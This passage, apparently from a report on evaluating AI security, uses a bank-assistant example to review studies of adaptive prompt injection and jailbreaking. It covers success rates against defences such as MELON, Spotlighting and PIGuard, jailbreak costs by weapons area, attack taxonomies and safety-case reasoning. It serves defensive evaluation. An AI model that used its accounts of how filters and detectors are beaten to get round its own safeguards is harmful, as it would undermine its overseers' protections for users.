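The team used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would make a forbidden answer more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model write variations on them. In the fourth family, people write attacks by hand. All four methods involve repeatedly trying attacks, checking how close they came to succeeding, and improving the best ones.

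Two of the defences change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the parts the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, failed every time. Of four filters that screen text for injections, three failed in more than 90% of scenarios and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

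Knowing the defence's design helped the attackers. A defence called MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions. On one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker had its full description.

These figures show that static tests gave far too favourable a picture. They do not show how much each defence contributes, because that requires an adaptive attack on the undefended system too. Nasr and colleagues ran one for 80 prompt-injection scenarios, allowing the search up to 800 queries in each. The table gives success rates for two models, with and without six of the defences:

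| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

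Against the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard both appear to solve the problem on Gemini, cutting the attack's success rate from 30% to zero. When the attacker adapts, with the same budget before and after the defence is added, MELON cuts the success rate from 100% to 89% and PIGuard cuts it to 71%. PIGuard also reduces the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes from 74% to 39%.

A static before-and-after test can also miss an improvement, as the GPT-5 Mini results show. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so its success rate could not fall. But Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, the margin of error on that 28-point fall is about 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences do not make a system more robust, which fits their Gemini results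 but is too strong a claim for GPT-5 Mini.

### The human contest

The same study included a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds took part and the search ran only once per scenario. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

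The contest also had versions of its scenarios with and without defences, and participants did not know that defences might be present. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% without a defence to 0.4% with MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. These rates are an imperfect measure of how hard the systems were to break, because one early break could lead to many successful submissions. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions.

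### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the defences by these results. They tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used, and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also gave the attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which a fraudster would not normally see.

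The team left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injected text cannot change such a plan and the attacks would have failed in most scenarios. These systems can do only a limited range of tasks, but a bank might accept that limit for a system that handles payments. The 12 failures are therefore strong evidence against testing with fixed attacks, but weaker evidence that no defence can work.

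### Nine ways to protect a secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues studied how long defences survive. They reported more than 20,000 attacks on an assistant whose instructions contained three secrets, such as an access code. An attacking model made ten attempts per round, kept the five best and developed new ones from them. They tested it against nine configurations, including one with no defence.

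After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked good. One that placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions had leaked only 0.4% of the time, and only a fragment of the instructions. When the team continued for up to 500 rounds, that defence suffered a critical leak in round 277. The other defences tested singly, except the output filter, had failed by then:

| Defence | Round of critical leak |
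|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking user input as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at start and end | 277 |
| Filtering the output in application code | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the assistant's instructions, so an attacker cannot persuade it to ignore its rule. The team tested it in six runs of 500 rounds each, three with the filter alone and three with all the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They describe this as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would be 30,000.

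This zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches with the secrets and instructions. The filter would already have blocked almost anything that the program could count as a leak, so more attacks could hardly have changed the result. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both.

The study's conclusions give too little weight to another result. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30. No recognisable secret therefore leaked in 500 rounds against the combined defences, even though each defence had failed on its own.

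It still makes sense to put critical rules in ordinary code. The bank could enforce its rule about confirming new payees through the payment system, which the assistant cannot alter. It could also check the ledger to see whether an attack succeeded, so that the test would not miss the same attacks as the defence.

### Web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents that browse websites for their users. The agents encountered pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to a harmful download, sign-in form or permission request. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a page over at most ten rounds. After the attacker chose a page, the researchers ran it three more times, so the final rates exclude the lucky runs that helped the page get chosen.

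Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. For the second kind, the researchers also tried explicit pop-ups from an older benchmark:

| Defence | Older fixed attacks | New fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| WARD-2B, which looks for malicious pages | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
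| SnapGuard, which checks screenshots | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

All three defences stopped every older attack. WARD-2B failed against the new fixed pages, before the attacker had adapted at all. SnapGuard seemed to do much better, but largely because of how the test pages looked. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which the pages' plain borders tended to set off. The attacker needed only a few rounds to get past SnapGuard.

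The table has no figure for an adaptive attack on the undefended agent because Zhang and colleagues did not report one. SnapGuard's 80.6% shows that it can be beaten, but without that baseline we cannot tell how much protection it still adds. Most of the tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger commercial agents.

The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Its failure rate on the fixed pages fell to zero for both kinds of agent, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one kind and 77% for the other. The zero covers only fixed attacks. A new adaptive attack on the retrained detector would show whether it had learned to recognise harmful pop-ups in general or only the ones it was trained on.

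### One attacker's thousands of attempts

Large numbers of attempts can make these studies look more conclusive than they are. If 15,000 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.02%. But that limit does not apply to an adaptive attacker, whose attempts build on one another and so amount to a single trial, as Kaur stresses. One attacker may spend thousands of attempts refining a poor idea, while another finds a better one on the first day.

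Three failed campaigns against the output filter therefore count as three trials, however many messages each contained. Even if all three were scored correctly, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed would be 63%.

The chance of success also changes within a campaign. Deep and colleagues found that serious leaks came suddenly, after long periods in which almost nothing worked. By the end of round 276, the defence with rules at both ends had withstood 2,760 attempts without a critical leak. Treating those attempts as independent would have put the upper limit on the chance of a critical leak at about 0.1% per attempt, but the defence failed in the next round. An attacker who has found a working method can also reuse it, so the success rate before the breakthrough is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

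The bank should instead run several campaigns with different testers and starting points, record how many attempts each needed for its first success, and keep campaigns that never succeed in the analysis. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but this covers only the scenarios that the search broke. Since the search broke only 47% of scenarios, the median over all of them is more than 800. Leaving out failed attacks can even make a defence look harmful. Prompt Sandwiching lowered the published median for GPT-5 Mini from 58 queries to 38, although fewer attacks succeeded.

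### Human and automated attackers

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues recommended human red teaming because people still found attacks that automated methods missed. Automated attackers have since improved a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute built an automated attack that worked against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people had seldom beaten in the 2025 public challenge.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and met its internal red-teaming goal ahead of a January 2027 target. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic compared the system with the best human entries in its bounty programmes. The system attacked three generations of classifiers on eight challenges about biological weapons. It beat the human entries in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other.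 It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

Anvil is Anthropic's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that people in one bounty programme worked for 430 hours and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. In a separate test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of information about a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

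Requests are an imperfect measure of effort, because a program may do a great deal of computing before it sends one. The bounty hunters and Anvil also had different budgets. Even so, a program may now break, within two days, a defence that withstands hundreds of hours of human effort. If the bank's fraudsters could use such programs, its testers should use them too, alongside people, who may think of attacks the programs miss.

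### Must a defence survive the strongest attacker?

Researchers disagree about what a defence must achieve to count as working. Nasr and colleagues take the strict view, standard in computer security, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design and has ample computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Like Herley, they hold that testing can never prove a defence secure.

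One reason for this strictness is that attackers can share what they find. If someone spends a month developing a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, everyone else can use it without repeating that work. Zhang and colleagues took only pages that had already beaten one web agent and tried them on two others, where they worked more than 80% of the time under every defence they tried. The effort needed to develop an attack may therefore protect only the first system it is used against.

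Others see a real benefit in making attacks take more effort, since most attackers are not the strongest possible. Cunningham and colleagues judged Anthropic's newer classifiers partly by two measures of that effort, how often testers found vulnerabilities and the shortest time anyone took to find one. A longer search also gives the company more time to notice repeated alarms and respond. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, as part of a broader defence.

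Much of the disagreement depends on whether attackers must break the defence once or repeatedly. Someone who extracts instructions for making a weapon needs to succeed only once, and the company cannot take the instructions back. A fraudster attacking a bank needs a new account whenever the bank closes the old one and a new method whenever it fixes the flaw. A defence that multiplies costs by ten may make the fraud unprofitable but could be nearly worthless against a well-funded group seeking the weapon.

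Strict standards also involve a budget. People trust modern encryption because breaking it would take far more computing power than anyone has, and not because it would be impossible with unlimited resources. Both sides can therefore use the same evidence if testers report how success rises with the attack budget. Suppose the bank's two groups of testers achieved these shares of their 40 goals:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Old assistant | New assistant |
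|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 70% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |

The bottom row shows that this defence fails if it has to survive the strongest attacker. It still increases the effort an attack takes, because attackers need ten times as many attempts to achieve the same share of goals. Reporting a single success rate would leave out one of these facts.

The threat model determines which row matters for a claim. If the bank suspends an account after ten suspicious messages and fraudsters find new accounts hard to open, the top row matters most. The bottom row matters most if a gang can open a thousand accounts or practise on a copy of the assistant. Limiting attempts can therefore make a filter that misses some attacks much more useful, so the bank should test the filter and the limit together.

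With 40 goals on each version, the 40-point gap at 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more if one attack achieved many goals at once. Each curve also describes only the attackers who produced it, so the bank should draw separate curves for amateurs, experts and automated attackers, and should not extend any of them beyond the number of attempts tested. A curve may flatten only because the attacker has run out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but they expected that restarting it several times would break more scenarios.

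To estimate fraud losses from attackers' effort, the bank would also need evidence about who attacks and how often. Even before gathering that evidence, it can replace "the defence works" with a claim that others could test: "Experts who knew the design and had 100 attempts per goal achieved 30% of their goals with the defence and 70% without it."

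## How much of the range of possible attacks has been tested?

An attacker who adapts can still overlook a kind of attack that would have worked. If the bank's testers never forge an invoice, their success rate will be the same whether or not a forged invoice would have fooled the assistant. Coverage is the share of relevant attacks that a test has sampled, so the bank can't measure it without knowing how many relevant attacks exist.

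### Why there is no total to divide by

For some security tests, the number of possible attacks is known. For example, a bank can try all 9,999 wrong four-digit PINs to check that a cash machine rejects them. Attacks written in ordinary language have no such list. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different strings of 50 tokens, and many attacks are longer.

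The share of that total that has been tested would mean little even if testers could calculate it, because nearly all the strings are gibberish and huge numbers of the rest differ by only a word or two. The bank might learn less from a billion near-copies of one attack than from 50 attacks that each use a different idea.

Testers therefore count kinds of attack, but researchers disagree about what the kinds are. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classification schemes, which had 1,488 categories in total. Only 779 concerned how an attacker constructs the text. The others concerned matters such as the attacker's goal or the route the text takes to the model.

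Their own scheme, PIAtlas, covers prompt injections and has six classes, according to which feature of the text the attacker manipulates:

- the instruction itself;
- its apparent source;
- how easily an inspector could read it;
- the reason it gives for complying;
- the situation it describes;
- the form of reply it asks for.

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and more than 130 narrower types. None of the 1,488 older categories required a seventh class, though Damianakis and Psounis call the classes an approximation and expect to revise them as new attacks appear.

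### A grid of targets and techniques

One substitute for the missing total is a grid of attackers' aims against their techniques. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues used one in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026) to audit the public benchmarks that researchers test models with. They had an AI model extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 security papers, then merged duplicates to leave 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known method had appeared under 29 names. They sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types, including 106 that had no example in the papers and that they added by reasoning about possible threats.

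The grid has 24 cells, in four rows and six columns. The rows come from STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats, and cover getting harmful content past a model's safety rules, hijacking its tools, extracting private information and disrupting the service. Each column is a defence that the attack gets around, such as safety training, input filters, or the separation between a user's instructions and outside material.

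Iyer and colleagues placed three widely used benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench tests 18 ways of getting harmful content out of a model, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injections against AI agents. Together they cover at most six cells, or 25% of the grid, and three further benchmarks added no new cells. No benchmark tests any attack meant to disrupt a service, although one published attack of this kind made models use up to 46 times as many tokens on their reasoning.

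The paper says that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but its table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. Only HarmBench shares no cell with the others.

The 25% also depends on what is counted. HarmBench only partially covers two of its four cells, and excluding those two reduces the total to four cells, or 17%. Counting attack types instead of cells raises coverage to about 80%, because most published types fall in the cells that the benchmarks cover. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a type may have few entries only because researchers have neglected it. This is a good reason not to rely on the 80%, but it doesn't make every cell equally important. A bank whose assistant can make payments should care far more about hijacked tools than about graphic stories.

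Some of the cell boundaries are also uncertain. When a second AI model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it put about a fifth of them in different cells. The taxonomy lists no attacks that extract information through injected instructions, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for them, so a grid built from published papers can omit attacks that researchers already know about.

A covered cell may have had very little testing. If the bank spread its 200 attacks evenly over 24 cells, each would get about eight. Even if all eight failed, the true success rate of attacks in that cell could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The bank should therefore publish the number of attacks in each cell as well as the number of cells it covered.

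### Building attacks from parts

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, created a total of its own by defining a set of building blocks and the rules for combining them. Timm and colleagues, whose results against one model illustrated earlier how much the source of attacks matters, used 67 blocks taken mostly from public sources:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request;
- 21 additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt;
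- 17 transformations of the text, such as encoding it;
- 6 follow-up messages.

An attack has one core strategy, any combination of 21 additions (including none), at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. This gives more than 100 million possible attacks, called variants in the study. Much of that number comes from the additions, since switching each one on or off gives about 2.1 million possibilities. Many variants therefore differ only slightly from one another.

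The team tested 1,500 variants on each model. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, also spread evenly, using blocks that tend to work in practice. The study excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses.

A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. There were 72 requests in each area. Running every variant on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team used a three-stage screen:

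| Stage | Requests per area | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | At least 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 75% |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, and only variants that passed it went on to the next stage. The first stage probably eliminated few good attacks, because a variant that the judge would score as successful on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

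The results differed sharply between models:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert set was half the size, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. For Grok, the share of universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% with random choice to 77% with expert choice.

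The expert's variants did best in the same areas as the random ones. When the ten combinations of these two models and the five areas were ranked by success rate, the expert and random rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding different ones. The expert set therefore tested the weak points more deeply but covered few additional ones.

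### How reliable was the judge?

An AI model scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as a success only if the response passed all three tests. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the model's scoring by labelling 600 responses by hand. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Occasional false positives could hardly make a variant count as a universal jailbreak, which requires 54 successes out of 72, so missed successes matter much more. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every variant, a variant that truly worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and one would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be well below the true numbers.

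The judge's error rates are uncertain. For the two models on which attacks often succeeded, the team balanced the labelled sample between responses the judge had counted as successes and responses it had not. The judge could miss a larger share of the real successes in a set where it counted fewer. The team also rechecked only the cases where the judge and the labeller disagreed, which could lower the measured error rates but not raise them.

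Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros. People checked 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and, after the recheck, found no jailbreaks. They did not repeat the check on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a thousand random failures leave open

The random variants were drawn from a defined pool, so their failure is evidence about the rest of the pool. If none of 1,000 independent draws succeeds, the zero-success rule from the section on statistics puts the 95% upper limit on the share of variants that work at about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million variants, that limit still allows for up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

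This calculation assumes a simple random sample, but the draws were spread evenly across 23 core strategies, with only about 43 for each. If all 43 draws for one strategy failed, as many as 6.7% of its variants could still work, so a single weak strategy could easily go unnoticed.

The share of attacks in the pool that work is also a poor estimate of an attacker's chance of success, because attackers don't choose at random. The expert did far better than random choice against Grok and Gemini. The expert's 500 failed attempts against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore valuable additional evidence, though they reflect one person's ideas about what works.

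Neither sample gives any information about attacks outside the pool, including the adaptive methods that the study left out because they were too expensive to run against so many requests.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also expressed each model's robustness as a price. Their simpler measure divides the cost of testing a model at random by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The result is $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total testing costs of about $3,700 and $5,000.

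A real attacker may need only one jailbreak. The study's Appendix B therefore models someone who tries variants in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes the longer test. The expected cost is roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × repetition factor

Each variant gets 8 attempts, and those that pass the first test get another 95. The repetition factor raises the number of attempts needed when the successful variants use mostly the same blocks, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

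Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one variant in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 passes both. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, which costs about 88 cents, and needs about 50 variants. The total is about $44, or $88 with a repetition factor of 2.

The model gives these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
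| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The two measures can give different results. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest area, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the model cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where Grok was jailbroken. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, which lower the average cost but do less to help someone who needs only one. When the team varied the model's settings, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the ranking of the four AI models did not.

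The entries of "over $14,200" are lower bounds. If no variant works, the formula divides by zero, so the team assumed that about three of the tested variants might have worked, the most that the zero-success rule allows at 95% confidence. Testing more variants without success would raise the bound even if the AI model had not changed. The formula should also give different bounds for models with different prices, but the study reports $14,200 for all four. That figure is safer to treat as a common cut-off than as a measurement of any one model.

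The bound also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one among the first hundred. All the figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum might pay almost nothing. FAR.AI therefore describes its leaderboard as a floor and warns that having no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

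### How often do new kinds still appear?

Testers can also learn about coverage without fixing a total in advance, by tracking how often they find a new kind of attack. If the bank's latest successful test attacks all repeat familiar tricks, it has some reason to think that few undiscovered ones remain. The Good–Turing estimate quantifies this. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

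Suppose the bank has collected 200 successful attacks over several rounds and sorted them by technique. Thirty of them belong to techniques that appear only once in the collection. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is:

kinds seen once ÷ successes collected = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

To see why this works, you can remove each success in turn and check whether its technique appears among the other 199. For 30 of the 200, it doesn't, so about 15% of future successes should also use techniques that are new to the collection.

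*STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs into software to find faults. The paper also calculates the expected wait for a discovery as one divided by the estimate. With an estimate of 15%, the bank should see a new kind of attack after about seven more successes.

The estimate depends on how finely the attacks in the bank are sorted. If every change of wording counts as a new kind, nearly all 200 will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the attacks are sorted into PIAtlas's six broad classes, every class might appear several times, and the estimate would be zero. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing from the bank or how harmful they are. A 15% chance could come from one fairly common technique or from hundreds of rare ones.

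### When attackers choose where to look

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states that the estimate assumes the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A fuzzer that keeps generating inputs in the same way may come close to this. People and adaptive programs don't, because each result influences what they try next. Testers who find a trick that works will usually repeat it, so kinds of attack seen only once become rare and the estimate falls, even though the rest of the range remains unexplored. Paying testers only for new ideas makes these kinds more common and raises the estimate.

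The results in Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a November 2026 paper, show how misleading a lack of new discoveries can be. AutoPI is an automated attacker that uses PIAtlas to guide its search. The researchers ran it in two ways against the same small open model on AgentDojo, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. One strategy kept refining an attack that was already strong, and the other worked through every type in the taxonomy:

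| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked by attempt 100 | By attempt 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine a strong attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Work through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 24 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

Refinement found no new working technique after attempt 100. A tester who saw only those results might conclude that 20 techniques were all that worked, but the other strategy found 31 against the same model. Even that strategy missed three techniques that worked when a different one was used. Refinement had the higher success rate but revealed fewer of the model's weaknesses, so a bank needs to report both the success rate and the number of techniques that worked.

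Restricting an attacker's choices can make its attacks more successful. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

The bank can reduce the problem by making a separate Good–Turing estimate for each team or method of attack. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses such estimates to choose, at each step, the source most likely to produce something new. This improves the search but gives no information about methods that nobody has tried.

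The same caution applies to the published literature. Iyer and colleagues found that about 18% of newly reported attacks still extend their taxonomy, which shows that a list of known attacks goes out of date. The figure is not the chance that a fraudster's next successful attack will be of a new kind, because researchers have good reason to publish attacks that look new.

Coverage also affects what a before-and-after test shows about a defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another automated attacker, ASPIRE, which counts distinct vulnerabilities as well as successful attacks. MELON removed 18.8% of the vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%, although PIGuard reduced the attack success rate most. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. A defence can therefore make every kind of attack less reliable without eliminating any.

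### Training on too few kinds of attack

Developers often train a model on the attacks that testers have found, so the defence may fail against attacks the testers missed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding that training on a narrow set of attacks raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7% (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*).

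He and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They had an automated attacker generate successful injections, then trained the model on safe responses to them. The attacker settled mainly on two templates that worked well. The researchers tested the model on five attack families left out of the planned training set, with 420 cases each. One family's success rate rose by five percentage points, or about 21 cases.

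That rise is weak evidence by itself. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. Pairing the cases might narrow the interval, but the paper gives only totals. The citation leaves out that the average over all five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

However, two of the five families used the templates that the automated attacker had settled on, so the average does not show whether the model also became better at resisting other attacks. If training had reduced the success rate of those two families to zero, the other three would have averaged about 33%, almost exactly as before. The published averages therefore fit a model that learned to resist only those two templates. They also fit some wider improvement, if the two familiar families still succeeded fairly often.

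Training had a cost as well. The share of ordinary tasks that the model completed without any attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for finding strategies unlike its earlier ones. After training on these attacks and some changes to the training method, attacks from the five families succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% against a version trained only on fixed attacks. This supports using a wider range of attacks, although the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of generating attacks automatically.

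A developer's experience supports the same conclusion. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted.

If the bank retrains its assistant, it should keep whole techniques out of the training data, as well as individual attacks, because testing with new wordings of a familiar template shows only whether the assistant has learned that template. The bank should also compare each technique's success rate before and after training, because the average can fall even if one technique has become more effective.

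### How to word a coverage claim

"We tested against all known attacks" is nearly impossible to check, because nobody has a complete list. A useful claim names the set of attacks and how the testers chose from it. The measures in this section support claims such as these:

| Evidence | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Grid | "We made at least ten attacks in each of 18 cells and none in the other six." |
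| Random sample from a pool | "None of 1,000 random combinations worked, so at 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of this pool works." |
| Expert choice | "One experienced tester chose 500 combinations from the same pool, and none worked." |
| New kinds | "Thirty of our 200 successes were of kinds we saw only once, so we were still finding new ones when we stopped." |

The bank should give the version and date of any taxonomy it uses. A test that tries 31 of 34 techniques covers 91% of the list, but only 78% if researchers later add six more. The bank should also report the number of techniques it tried separately from the number that worked, since the first measures how broad the test was and the second measures how many of those techniques the assistant is vulnerable to.

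Breaking the results down by kind of attack can change what the bank's overall figures mean. Suppose 150 of the attacks on each version were typed messages and 50 were forged documents. Successful typed attacks might have fallen from 20 to 2 while successful document attacks rose from 4 to 8. The totals would still be 24 before and 10 after. With only 50 documents per version, the rise could be due to chance, but the overall fall would give a fraudster who can send invoices no reason to give up.

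The bank could then write: "We tested each version with 150 typed attacks and 50 forged documents. The number of successful attacks fell from 20 to 2 for typed attacks and rose from 4 to 8 for forged documents. We used 12 of the 34 techniques in the October 2026 version of PIAtlas. We did not test instructions hidden in images or attacks spread over several conversations."

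## How is the evidence built into an argument that risk is low enough?

The bank can now describe its 400-attack test precisely, but that alone does not justify letting the assistant make payments. The bank also has to show how the results relate to the losses it can tolerate, and what else must be true for losses to stay within that limit. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that outsiders can check each step.

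### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose the bank's top claim is that attacks through the assistant will cost no more than $150,000 a year on average. The bank would divide this into smaller claims until it could test or inspect each one. Evidence, such as a log of attacks or a payment ledger, establishes the facts at the bottom of the argument. The context states the conditions under which the claims should hold, such as the model version, the customers who can use the assistant and the largest payment it can make.

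An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Lee and colleagues describe it as a rule that bridges the two. Authors can easily leave it out because the connection seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The template offers evidence for one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. The bank would make the same mistake if it supported a claim about fraudsters with only its log, in which testers succeeded in 10 of 200 attacks. It also has to explain why fraudsters should do no better than the testers.

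A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), sort defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. For example, a fraudster steals $400,000 through the assistant in its first month.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The judge may have missed thefts that the assistant split into several small payments.
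- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its connection to the claim. The log may be accurate, but the testers typed every attack and real fraudsters send invoices.

The bank should write down every defeater it can think of and try to answer each one. Testing with forged invoices would answer the objection about typed attacks, but that answer would have its own defeater if every invoice came from the same template. Any defeater the bank cannot answer should stay in the document so that readers can judge how much doubt remains.

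### Two notations

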